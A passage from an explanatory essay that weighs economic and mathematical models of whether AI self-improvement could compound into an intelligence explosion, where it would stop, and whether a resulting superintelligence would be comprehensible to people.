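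For AI research as a whole, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the return is about 1. They use a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that efficiency triples every year in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Research staff and AI chips have also roughly tripled each year. If research is fully automated, 1 is the threshold at which self-improvement can sustain itself, so a modest error in the estimate could change the conclusion.

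The uncertainty is much larger than that. Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025) estimate that pretraining efficiency improves 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest. For all training stages combined, Parker Whitfill and colleagues estimated 3.5-fold growth in 2025, and Ho estimated tenfold in 2026. With research effort tripling each year, these figures imply returns between about 0.4 and 2.1.

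The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also estimated a model of self-improvement. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, they found that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last and that ideas are probably getting harder to find. These findings make an explosion less likely, but they show only that β is above zero, and β would have to be above λ to prevent one.

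### How strong the loop is now

The standard model describes research that AI has fully automated. Cunningham and colleagues also tried to estimate how strong the loop is today, while people still do part of the work. In their calculation, self-sustaining acceleration requires

return to research × effort gained from capability × capability gained from efficiency > 1

Cunningham and colleagues use a value of 1 for the return to research. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI into one score. In Epoch AI's data, a model's score rises by about 6.5 points each time its training compute rises 2.7-fold, or about 4.5 points for each doubling. They assume that better algorithms raise the score as much as an equal increase in compute.

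The remaining quantity is the effort gained from capability, meaning how much more research a company gets done with a model that scores one point higher. Cunningham and colleagues have almost no direct evidence about this, so they calculate the minimum gain needed to keep the pace of progress steady. That threshold is 1 divided by 6.5, or about 15 per cent per point. A doubling of efficiency adds 4.5 points, which at that rate roughly doubles research effort. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would reach the threshold if switching to the newer model made its research 15 per cent more productive.

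Their rough estimate of the actual figure is 9 per cent. They assume that AI gave engineers no clear benefit in February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than that model, and Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity from using Claude. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point. A doubling of efficiency would then raise research effort by slightly less than half, so each round would take longer than the one before.

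Measuring capability on a different scale wouldn't change this result. If an index gave twice as many points for the same improvement, each point would lead to half as much extra research, and the product would stay the same. The calculation therefore avoids the scale problem that affects the proportionality thesis.

The fourfold gain is a much weaker part of the estimate. It is self-reported and probably too high, and it came from users of Mythos Preview, whereas the 16 points are for Opus 4.8. It is also an average over a period when AI was becoming more useful. They think the gain per point has been rising, because going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The latest points may therefore be worth more than 9 per cent each.

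The threshold depends heavily on which estimate of efficiency growth is correct. Keeping everything else in the calculation the same gives:

| Growth in algorithmic efficiency per year | Return to research | Research gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 1 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

With tenfold growth, the threshold falls below the estimated 9 per cent, and AI progress would already be compounding. But research effort may have been growing much faster than the assumed threefold a year, in which case the return is lower and the threshold is higher. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

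Cunningham and colleagues also propose estimating the gain per index point from spending. Older data on the trade-off between better models and more copies suggest that one extra point is worth about as much as 15 to 30 per cent more AI researchers. The effect on total research effort depends on the share of the research budget spent on running AI researchers. A company would have to spend between half and all of that budget on them to reach the 15 per cent threshold. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on the actual share.

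### Naam's more sceptical estimate

The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam, in a September 2026 guest post on the Noahpinion blog, estimated that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues infer the loop's strength from researchers' reports of their own productivity, and their figures imply that it would have to be only about 1.7 times stronger. Naam gives more weight to how well AI does real research without help, and to diminishing returns at each stage between research and better AI. He expects AI to improve itself autonomously at some point, but doubts that this would lead to runaway superintelligence without a major conceptual breakthrough.

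Naam's main evidence on unaided research comes from OpenAI. The company's models completed, without help, 86 per cent of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. They reached an 80 per cent success rate only on tasks of up to roughly 15 minutes. From benchmark scores, Naam would have expected GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the company's 2026 models, to reach that rate on tasks of about four hours. He acknowledges that the benchmark tasks and OpenAI's tasks are not directly comparable.

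This is good evidence that automation is incomplete. It is weaker evidence about whether self-improvement compounds, because an agent that occasionally needs human help can still greatly increase what a researcher gets done.

Naam's follow-up, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, addresses duplicated effort. He argues that many agents can finish many separate problems sooner, but that on a single hard problem the benefit of extra agents shrinks very quickly and may disappear. This corresponds to a low λ in the standard model. If Naam is right, better algorithms could supply millions more AI researchers without speeding up the discoveries that matter most. He also says that the experimental data are more limited than he would like.

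In one such experiment, METR tested whether agents could speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. Cunningham and colleagues describe the results, which METR published in July 2026. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress roughly levelled off once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. Human contributors cost about $2,500 for each 1 per cent of extra speed, and the returns to further spending fell much more slowly for them than for the agents. The evidence on the agents comes from a single run, so it is only suggestive. If the pattern is general, a company could use AI to find the easy improvements but would still need people for the rest.

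Noahpinion also quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who expects automated researchers to speed up progress radically. He argues that AI has overtaken the best people within a few years wherever it could practise thousands of times on problems with checkable answers, and that AI research has such problems too. Because the systems work fast and never stop, he thinks each one could do about 50 times as much per week as a human researcher. This argument mainly supports automation and a large initial jump. In the standard model, doing 50 times as much work has the same effect as having 50 times as many chips. It speeds up progress but leaves the power of A unchanged, so it cannot turn a loop that slows down into one that accelerates.

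### Whether chips would hold research back

Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Epoch AI estimates that about 90 per cent of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went on experiments, and 10 per cent on final training runs. If AI researchers multiplied while the number of chips stayed the same, they might spend most of their time waiting for results.

The seriousness of this bottleneck depends on how far better thinking can replace experiments. If it cannot replace them at all, Thorstad's point about bottlenecks applies, and experiments that take up half of a project would limit the speedup to twofold. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a less restrictive formula, which he takes from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

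software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

Under this formula, ten times as much labour makes progress 3.5 times as fast, and a thousand times as much makes it 45 times as fast. More labour always speeds up progress, but compounding becomes harder because AI labour now counts only to the power 0.55. This lowers the power of A in the standard model from 1+λ−β to 1+0.55λ−β. With a return of 1, the loop would slow down even if AI did all the thinking. It could avoid this only if better algorithms also reduced the resources that experiments need.

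The same correction may explain much of the gap between Naam's estimates and those of Cunningham and colleagues, who note that a gain in people's productivity overstates the gain in research as a whole. Multiplying their 9 per cent per point by 0.55 gives about 5 per cent, so the loop would have to be about three times stronger. They also mention a METR survey in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, far less than Anthropic's fourfold gain. With a twofold gain and the same correction, the loop would have to be about 6.5 times stronger, which is within Naam's range.

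In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how far labour can replace compute. They used changes in the relative price of the two inputs. If companies use much more of whichever becomes cheaper, the inputs are probably good substitutes. The two versions of their model gave conflicting results, so the study does not settle whether compute would be a bottleneck.

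Whether self-improvement can sustain itself depends heavily on whether experiments have to grow along with the largest models. If small tests are enough, better algorithms and a more careful choice of tests can get more progress from a fixed stock of chips. If only tests near full size are informative, each test needs more computing power as the models grow.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest an experiment in which AI companies give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute. A cheaper version would use AI labour instead of people. Companies could also ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice both, which would be cheaper still.

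### Algorithms that need scale, and data

Training compute may also be a bottleneck. Estimates by Gundlach and colleagues suggest that many new algorithms help large models more than small ones, so their benefits depend partly on having enough compute to train a large one. If a company stopped buying chips, its AI researchers might keep finding better algorithms but lack the compute to use them fully.

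Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which a model's capability equals its training compute multiplied by either its algorithmic efficiency or its training compute, whichever is smaller. With 100 units of compute, raising efficiency from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising it further adds nothing. Efficiency could then grow explosively after capability had stopped improving.

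But the history of AI may exaggerate the problem. Companies have been buying more chips every year, so their researchers have looked for algorithms that work well at large scale and have had little reason to look for others. With a fixed stock of chips, they might look for algorithms that get more out of small training runs, as university researchers already do to some extent. Nobody has yet tried this with a leading company's resources, so the past record is a limited guide.

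Some gains that look like better algorithms may come from better data. Beren Millidge argued in 2025 that most algorithmic progress is data progress, including the filtering of pretraining text and the expensive data used in later stages of training. Filtering seems to give a one-time boost, because a company can remove the junk from its data only once. Data for the later stages may be easier to expand, especially if AI systems can design their own practice problems. The self-improvement loop would then produce some of its own training data, at least for problems with checkable answers.

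### Loops through other fields

Progress in one field can relieve a shortage in another. Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek modelled this in *When does automating AI research produce explosive growth?* (April 2026), treating AI research as one part of a network of fields that supply one another with better technology.

A field accelerates if a 1 per cent rise in its level speeds up further improvement by more than 1 per cent. Suppose that a 1 per cent improvement in either software or hardware speeds up further improvement by 0.8 per cent in the same field and 0.3 per cent in the other. Neither field would accelerate alone, but if both improve by 1 per cent, further improvement in each becomes 1.1 per cent faster, so they accelerate together.

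For a larger network, Davidson and colleagues arrange these figures in a matrix and calculate its dominant eigenvalue, which measures how strongly the whole network amplifies itself. The network accelerates if this eigenvalue exceeds 1. An estimate for software alone, like the calibration above, can therefore underestimate the wider economy's potential to accelerate.

The loops through hardware and the economy take longer, however, which is one reason Cunningham and colleagues left them out of their calibration. A company might sustain acceleration over a decade, with help from the rest of the economy, even if it could not do so in a single year with the chips it already had.

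### More AI researchers or more capable ones

The standard model treats research effort as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) rejects this assumption. Tadepalli finds it implausible that any number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

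Tadepalli therefore divides AI research into many tasks. *Capability* is the share of those tasks that AI can do, and *efficiency* is how much work it gets from each unit of compute on the tasks it can do. He finds that acceleration sustains itself only if both improve fast enough, and that fast improvement in one can't make up for slow improvement in the other.

If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need humans limit total research output. Using Tadepalli's figure for how far tasks can replace one another, unlimited AI labour raises that output at most about 6-fold when AI can do half the tasks and about 370-fold when it can do 90 per cent. If only capability improves, AI can do more tasks, but the company has to spread the same amount of AI labour more thinly across them.

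In this model, acceleration can continue without AI ever doing every task, if the share that only people can do keeps shrinking fast enough. People then concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks. Compounding could therefore begin before automation is complete. But the model requires the human share to shrink at a steady rate relative to technological progress. If there are some tasks that AI can never do, perhaps choosing research directions, they will eventually stop the acceleration.

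Tadepalli estimates separate returns for improvements in capability and in efficiency. Both have to exceed 1 for acceleration to sustain itself. His estimates are 3.45 for capability (95 per cent interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52), and both are very uncertain. When he drew random values from the plausible range of each input, acceleration sustained itself in 49 per cent of the draws. Efficiency had the lower return in 80 per cent of the draws.

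Tadepalli's figure of 49 per cent does not account for shortages of compute for training or experiments, and adding either would probably lower it. His estimate for capability may also be too high. He bases it on METR's time horizon, which has doubled every four to seven months, and on how long research tasks take people. In the OpenAI data that Naam cites, the tasks that models could reliably finish alone were about as long in July as on average over the first seven months of 2026, though changes in the mix of tasks could hide some improvement. If AI is progressing more slowly at real research than on METR's tests, capability could be the bottleneck after all.

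In this analysis, the most useful input to measure is the growth rate of efficiency. Among the fifth of draws with the slowest growth, none led to self-sustaining acceleration, compared with 85 per cent among the fastest fifth. By Tadepalli's calculation, knowing this rate would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether the acceleration occurs, while knowing all the other inputs together would remove 24 per cent. AI companies could probably calculate the rate from records of their own training runs.

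### Anthropic's faster progress

In November 2026, METR published the most detailed outside study so far of whether AI is speeding up a company's progress. Its staff spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

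METR's findings weaken one of Naam's arguments, that there was no sign yet of faster progress, but outsiders cannot fully check these findings. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the size of the speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one treats the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times if models from other companies are included. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers.

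Tadepalli disputes the share of the speedup that METR attributed to AI. He argues that if AI makes researchers more productive, the company has a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments, and that this extra compute causes part of the speedup. Using Greenblatt's formula, he reduces AI's share to less than half. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, a blog post by an OpenAI employee, mentions the similar objection that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing faster than its models' capabilities.

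This objection matters a great deal for compounding, because chips count as an outside input. If new chips caused much of the speedup, the loop through research alone may be too weak to sustain itself. Even METR's 80 per cent would not prove that the loop can sustain itself, because a single large boost from automation, or a loop with a power below 1, would also speed up progress for a while.

The study also gives newer productivity figures, but they come from informal polls and interviews. Employees with access to Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. If research effort really doubled between those models, the loop would be above Cunningham and colleagues' threshold as long as the newer model scored less than 4.5 index points higher. If only labour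 doubled, and research effort scales with labour to the power 0.55, the newer model's lead would have to be under about 2.5 points.

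## How fast self-improvement could run and where it would stop

Even if self-improvement can sustain itself for a while, the reach step holds only if it lasts until AI far exceeds people. In many models, AI improves continuously, and if growth keeps accelerating, ability becomes infinite at a definite date. In Tadepalli's model, for example, the conditions for sustained acceleration are the same as those for reaching infinity in finite time. But real AI improves in steps, because developers have to design, train and deploy a system before it can help with the next one, and the length of those steps affects how fast the process can run.

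### Accelerating growth that never reaches infinity

A quantity can grow faster than exponentially and still be finite at every date. Ord gives an example in which AI researchers learn a little from one another, so each contributes slightly more as their number rises. If each researcher's contribution is proportional to the logarithm of the total, the number of digits in the total roughly doubles at regular intervals, so the population might go from ten to a hundred, then to ten thousand, then to a hundred million. Its percentage growth rate keeps rising forever. Kurzweil, despite his association with the singularity, preferred this kind of curve because he could not see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

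In continuous models, this kind of growth requires a rather special equation. Ord shows that it becomes the normal case once a model includes the generation time, which is the time it takes to get from one AI system to the improved one it helped build.

If every generation of AI takes three months, 40 generations fit into a decade. Each starts with finite ability and adds a finite amount, so ability is still finite at the end of the decade, however large the additions. The same holds if generation times vary but never fall below three months.

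Ability can become infinite by a definite date only if infinitely many generations fit in before then, so generation times must shrink towards zero, and do so fast enough. If the first generation takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year and so on, a hundred generations take about 5.2 years and a million take about 14.4. The total grows without limit, so infinitely many generations never fit. But if the first generation takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many fit into two years.

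Ord's Singularity Theorem combines this requirement with one about ability. Ability reaches infinity at a definite date if, and only if, both of these hold:

- The generation times add up to a finite total.
- Ability eventually passes every finite level.

Far exceeding one condition cannot make up for failing the other. In one of Ord's examples, each generation multiplies ability by 2 to the power of its current level, which is extremely fast growth, but there is no singularity because generation times shrink only as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. In another example, each generation adds less ability than the one before, but generation times shrink slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01 for the nth generation. Ability then does reach infinity, but if the first generation takes a year, this takes about a century, and halfway through that century ability has risen by only about 70 units. Knowing whether a curve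 has a singularity is therefore little help in predicting how soon AI would surpass people.

### Solomonoff's example with a minimum generation time

Ord's clearest illustration comes from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who published it in 1985. Suppose that AI systems take over the work of making computers faster, and that the first doubling of speed takes two years. The AI researchers then run on the new computers and work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that half a year, and so on. The total is

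2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

so computing speed becomes infinite after four years.

Now suppose that no generation can take less than three months. The first four doublings happen as before. The fifth would have taken about six weeks, but it now takes three months, as does every doubling after it.

| Doublings | Total increase in speed | Time with no minimum | Time with a three-month minimum |
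|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16-fold | 3.75 years | 3.75 years |
| 7 | 128-fold | 3.97 years | 4.5 years |
| 10 | About 1,000-fold | 1.4 days short of 4 years | 5.25 years |
| 20 | About a millionfold | 2 minutes short of 4 years | 7.75 years |
| Infinitely many | Infinite | 4 years | Never |

Without a minimum time for each doubling, AI would have to design and manufacture the twentieth generation of computers in two minutes. With the minimum, growth becomes exponential after the fourth doubling, at 16-fold a year. There is then no singularity, but a 128-fold increase arrives only about six months later than it would without the minimum.

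Three months is very little time to make new chips. If the minimum were one year, the 128-fold increase would take 8 years and the millionfold increase 21. Solomonoff also assumed that every doubling needs the same amount of research, whereas keeping Moore's law going has taken more and more labour and capital. Correcting that assumption slows the process further but does not stop it.

The same test can be applied to Bostrom's illustration, in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and becomes infinite after 18. Suppose the machine's contribution to its own design rises only when a new generation arrives, every three months. After 18 months, its intelligence is then about 11 times the starting level. After two years it is about 6,000 times that level, and three months later the multiple has more than 300 digits. A minimum generation time prevents infinite intelligence here, but keeping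 growth within a physically sensible range would take a ceiling, or resistance that does not keep falling as Bostrom assumed.

This difference arises because Solomonoff's generations each double the speed, while Bostrom's later generations bring larger and larger gains. This is also why Ord warns against using the doubling time in place of the generation time. The doubling time can shrink towards zero even if every generation takes three months, since a single generation may contain many doublings.

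Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times could get arbitrarily close to zero. He finds it plausible that an explosion would go through several phases. At first, human researchers would drive exponential progress. As AI took over, generation times would fall and growth would be faster than exponential. Once generation times reached their minimum, progress would be exponential again, but much faster than at first, and it would eventually level off near a ceiling.

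Observers would find it hard to tell which phase came next. If some measure of AI grew by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next, 30 per cent in the one after and so on, it would reach about 310 times its starting value after a year and would always remain finite, though the early growth might look as if it were heading for infinity. Ord argues that nobody can confirm or rule out an approaching singularity from growth over a limited period without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve. He suggests that regulators could require AI companies to report their generation times.

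### How long a generation takes

Bostrom called the rise from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence the "takeoff". In his terms, a fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. A fast takeoff looks difficult given how long it currently takes to develop each new generation of AI.

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) compares three feedback loops, in which AI improves its own software, designs better chips or, with the help of robots, builds more chip factories. The paper estimates the delay in each loop and how much the loop could add to effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. It then expresses these gains as a number of jumps the size of the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3 or from GPT-3 to GPT-4, each of which took a roughly thousandfold increase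 in effective compute.

| Loop | Main delay | Possible gain in effective compute | Equivalent jumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a new leading model | 10 trillion-fold | About 4 |
| Chip technology | Many months to change production and build up a stock of new chips | A further millionfold | About 2 |
| Chip production | Years to build new factories | A further 100,000-fold, and a billionfold more by capturing all the sun's energy from space | About 2 to 5 |

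Some loops are much faster than any of these, since an agent can rewrite the software around it in seconds. But Ord points out that this software is a tiny part of what makes AI better at research, so an agent that kept redesigning it would probably soon run out of improvements. At the other extreme, he thinks replacing the light-based machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades.

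Better algorithms might also shorten training itself. In a report for Forethought, Eth and Davidson accept that training a system from scratch takes months, but they suggest possible ways around this delay. A company that doubles its algorithmic efficiency could, for example, halve a three-month training run and still get an equally good model. It would then give up the better model it could have trained in the full three months, so it cannot use the whole gain for both faster training and larger improvements.

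In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden considered both the speed and the size of a software explosion. They guessed there was about a 60 per cent chance that it would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that it would compress more than ten years into that time. Their central estimate was that each doubling of the cognitive work put into AI research doubles software efficiency 1.2 times, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. The low end is well below the level at which the loop can sustain itself.

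The estimated ceiling is even less certain. Davidson and Houlden asked various people how far AI efficiency could improve beyond that of the human brain, and had others review the guesses. In a reply on LessWrong, one of the two called these estimates "especially speculative" and agreed that the true uncertainty was much greater than the model's range. He accepted that a wider range would make very dramatic explosions more likely. It would presumably also make very small ones more likely.

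Algorithmic efficiency would take about 27 years to improve 10 trillion-fold at the threefold annual growth that Cunningham and colleagues use, and less than three years at ten times that pace. So even if the ceiling on software is very high, the gains could arrive gradually or very suddenly.

### What a delay does to the loop

Mikhail Burtsev of the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences built a delay into the equations in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026). His model has a reproduction number, like the one that measures how many people each patient infects in an epidemic. The number compares how much an improvement speeds up later research with how much harder it makes the next improvement. If it is above 1, the effects of small improvements grow from one development cycle to the next.

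The delay limits how fast this growth can be. If the reproduction number is 2 and a cycle takes six months, the effect of an extra improvement can at most double every six months, however much effort a company puts into research. Faster growth would require a shorter cycle or a higher reproduction number.

Burtsev then simulated progress towards a fixed limit. He placed artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning broad competence across many tasks, halfway to the limit and superintelligence four fifths of the way. With no feedback from AI to research, superintelligence arrived 72 years after AGI. Feedback too weak to amplify itself still cut the gap to 53 years. In three scenarios with progressively stronger feedback, the gap was 11.8, 2.7 and 0.45 years.

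The shortest gap between AGI and superintelligence is less than the model's six-month delay. In that case, AI that had reached the AGI threshold came too late to contribute to the rise to superintelligence, and less capable earlier systems did the research. A fast takeoff therefore does not necessarily need many generations of AI, if AI is already speeding up research enormously before it reaches the human level.

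These intervals are not forecasts. Burtsev says no direct measurements yet constrain the strength of the feedback or how quickly research gets harder. His scenarios also assume that superintelligence lies below the limit, so they can show how long AI might take to reach superintelligence but not whether it can. The limit guarantees that every burst of self-amplifying progress ends, because research gets harder without bound as AI approaches it.

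### Where the ceilings are

This section assumes that AI can already do AI research as well as people can, so any ceiling on that ability must be at or above the human level. Ceilings on other abilities could still be below the human level, and a ceiling only slightly above it would also prevent AI from becoming superintelligent.

**Physics and intelligence itself.** Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world. Ord adds that it could lose an unfairly balanced game and might be unable to predict chaotic systems. People are already close to the limit at some tasks, such as noughts and crosses. For most intellectual work, the limit is probably far above human ability, since the brain has to fit inside a skull and run on about 20 watts, and a data centre has neither restriction. The highest levels of intelligence might take more energy than one star supplies, and Ord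 notes that growth beyond the solar system would be slow. But these constraints would hardly prevent AI from surpassing people.

**Chips.** The best possible silicon chip may be far less efficient than physics allows. But if existing chips can already run AI researchers as good as people, all of the millionfold improvement that Davidson and colleagues expect from better chips would take AI beyond the human level. A shortage of chips or power could limit progress sooner. Cunningham and colleagues report that at least 20 American data centre projects were cancelled because of local opposition in the first three months of 2026.

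Burtsev explores the effect of such a shortage by assuming that superintelligence needs a hundred times as much compute as AGI. In his example, available compute grows by about 28 per cent a year, so a hundredfold increase takes 18 years. It would take about four years at the 3.3-fold annual growth in the world's AI computing capacity that Cunningham and colleagues cite. A shortage could stretch a takeoff from months to years or decades, depending on how much spare capacity existed at the start.

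Self-improvement limited to the present kind of algorithm could go no further than the best possible neural network, which might be far less capable than the best system that could run on the same hardware. The brain proves that human-level ability is possible, but today's methods may not be able to produce all of it. Self-improvement of this kind could therefore stop below human level for some abilities, such as learning efficiently from a few examples.

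Some parts of current AI development are close to a limit. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of low-level code that already achieves 50 per cent efficiency, so it can become at most twice as efficient. They expect "growth spurts" that fade once AI has improved the parts it is good at and the other parts limit further progress.

A new kind of algorithm would raise the ceiling on self-improvement. Burtsev's model allows for this, and progress could then come in bursts separated by slower periods. AI researchers could look for the new algorithm themselves, but checking whether a new approach is promising is much harder than checking whether a program runs faster.

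**Training data.** Much of what people know is missing from the data that companies have or could collect during a rapid takeoff. Ord mentions knowledge that is hard to put into words or that depends on context. A surgeon may know by touch when tissue is about to tear, and an experienced manager may know which colleague's objections to take seriously. AI's progress in such skills could stop below the human level. But in mathematics and programming, AI can generate its own problems and check its answers, so data need not limit it to the level of the people who wrote its first training texts.

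Some experiments take a long time no matter who designs them. A drug trial, for example, may have to follow patients for years. Cleverer researchers can choose better experiments and learn more from each one, but they cannot make a patient age faster. This limits the speed of progress but not its final level. Ord points out that accelerating growth becomes linear if ability can rise only by a fixed amount each year, and exponential if its percentage growth has a maximum. Either could eventually take AI far beyond people, but linear growth might take so long that nobody would call it an explosion.

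Ord also considers whether self-improvement could stall before reaching any of these ceilings because of a limitation in the AI that started it. For instance, each new system might be larger and more complicated than the last, until the AI could no longer manage the complexity. Since such a limit would depend on the starting system, two intelligence explosions could end at very different levels.

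None of these arguments implies a general ceiling just above the human level, and it would be a coincidence if there were one. It is harder to say whether AI would surpass people at everything or only at tasks with plentiful data and quick tests.

### Narrow and broad ability

Cunningham and colleagues use "narrow" for the abilities that help AI find better algorithms and "broad" for those that make it useful in the wider economy. The self-improvement loop needs only narrow ability, so it can continue even if AI gets no better at running a company or negotiating a treaty.

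Suppose that every doubling of algorithmic efficiency adds 10 points to AI's score on a test of narrow ability. On a test of broad ability, the first doubling also adds 10 points, but each later doubling adds half as much as the one before. The total gain in broad ability will never reach 20 points, however quickly the doublings arrive. If human experts start 30 points ahead on that test, AI will never catch up with them. This could be true even if efficiency had a finite-time singularity.

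Cunningham and colleagues think self-sustaining acceleration is more likely in the near term for narrow ability than for broad ability, because computers already outperform people at many well-defined optimization problems, while broad ability may depend on scarce data. AI might then solve long-standing mathematical puzzles and find new materials through computational chemistry, while progress in messier fields remains slow.

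This is a concrete version of what Chalmers called a correlation obstacle, and it is a stronger objection to the reach step than the impossibility of infinite growth. An AI system that transformed mathematics but remained a mediocre diplomat would not be a superintelligence. The split could also weaken the self-improvement loop, because some parts of AI research, including the search for major new ideas, are hard to check.

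The main reply is that progress in narrow areas may lead to progress in others. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, a narrow system trying to raise its benchmark scores discovers an algorithm that learns from very few examples and keeps learning while in use. AI could then quickly acquire abilities for which little data exists.

This reply is plausible because researchers can measure how fast a system learns by giving it unfamiliar tasks and counting the attempts it needs. That makes fast learning a suitable target for the narrow loop. But a fast learner still needs experience to learn from. A negotiator may find out only years later whether a treaty worked, and even then may not know whether a different treaty would have worked better. Spillover could therefore bring AI to the level of the best people in such fields, and somewhat past it, without giving it the enormous lead it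 might gain in mathematics.

Self-improvement could also leave people well behind even if it fell far short of infinity. Ord points out that it could be dangerous even if it only made progress ten times as fast, with no further acceleration. At that speed, the progress that MacAskill and Moorhouse describe between 2019 and early 2025, when AI went from writing barely coherent text to outscoring experts with PhDs, would have taken about seven months.

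## Whether a superintelligence would be beyond human comprehension

If the automation, compounding and reach steps all hold, AI will far exceed human abilities. The incomprehensibility step adds that people cannot understand how such systems think or what they produce. The usual definition of "superintelligence" covers only what a system can do, although popular accounts often include incomprehensibility in the term's meaning. People may be able to understand a superintelligence's inventions but not its thinking, or the reverse.

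### What people might fail to understand

Understanding an AI system can mean understanding its inner workings, its reasons for a particular act, or the things it makes. A driver can know that a navigation program chose the coast road because the motorway is closed, without knowing how the program works. The engineers behind a language model can print out every number in the model and still not know why it gave a certain answer. A chemist could work out how a new drug acts while knowing nothing about the system that designed it.

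"Cannot" is also ambiguous. A theory might be impossible for any human to grasp, whatever help they had. It might be too hard for an unaided person but manageable with a better teacher, better software or an enhanced brain. Or people might lack the time. For example, Anthropic's monitoring system flags 100,000 transcripts each week. Reading them all, at 20 minutes each, would take more than 800 full-time staff, even if every transcript were easy to follow.

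People can check a result without understanding it. Anyone can check a finished sudoku in a minute or two without knowing how the solver found the numbers. Someone who understands an answer can also explain why it is right and use the same idea on a new problem, so researchers can test for understanding by looking for these abilities.

### The comparison with animals

Vinge compared the arrival of superhuman minds with humans' rise above the animals. Even in his happiest scenario, where the machines willingly serve people, the people live in "a new universe we never really understood". Chalmers uses a similar comparison, between people and mice, to define superintelligence. The comparison may suggest that people wouldn't understand a superintelligence, just as mice don't understand people.

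That conclusion requires more than a gap of equal size. Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour, so his gap is in ability, and a large gap in ability need not bring a large gap in comprehension. Explaining a bridge to someone depends on some specific abilities that people have and mice lack: using language, writing down an intermediate step and coming back to it, and asking what a word means. If these abilities account for most of the difference in comprehension between mice and people, an equal gap above the human level might not have the same effect.

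A defender can reply that mice don't know which abilities they lack, and that people may likewise lack an ability they can't imagine. This is possible, but it is hard to see what would count as evidence for it. Vinge also allowed, in his example of the speeded-up dog, that the dog's mind might do better if somebody "cleverly rewired" it first. The same may be true of people, in which case the analogy supports a limit only on unaided human minds.

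The analogy also understates what animals know about people. Rats learn to avoid traps, and a dog that sees its owner pick up the lead knows a walk is coming. Neither understands physics or law, but each understands some of the human behaviour that affects it. People might understand a superintelligence in the same partial way, and that could be very useful.

### Truths that a kind of mind cannot grasp

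The philosopher Colin McGinn made the best-known case that humans cannot, even in principle, understand some things in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989). He called a kind of mind "cognitively closed" to a theory if its ways of forming concepts cannot lead it to grasp that theory. A monkey may be able to grasp what a rat cannot, and a person what a monkey cannot. Human minds are also biological products with particular strengths, so McGinn saw no reason to expect them to be able to grasp everything.

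McGinn's main example was consciousness. He thought that some natural property of the brain explains it, but that people cannot form a concept of this property. Introspection gives people access to their experiences but not to the brain, and observing the brain never reveals the experiences. He concluded that neither introspection nor observation could supply the concept that links the brain to experience.

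If he is right about closure, a superintelligence that forms concepts differently from humans might hold theories that no person could grasp, even with better teaching and more time, unless the human mind itself changed.

The comparison with monkeys is weaker than it looks. A monkey can't understand the question "What is an electron?", let alone the answer, whereas people can state the problem of consciousness quite precisely. That doesn't guarantee that they could understand a solution. But McGinn's case also depends heavily on people's failure to find the missing concept, and they may be able to learn an answer from somebody else even if they can't find it themselves.

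### Accurate explanations and comprehensible ones

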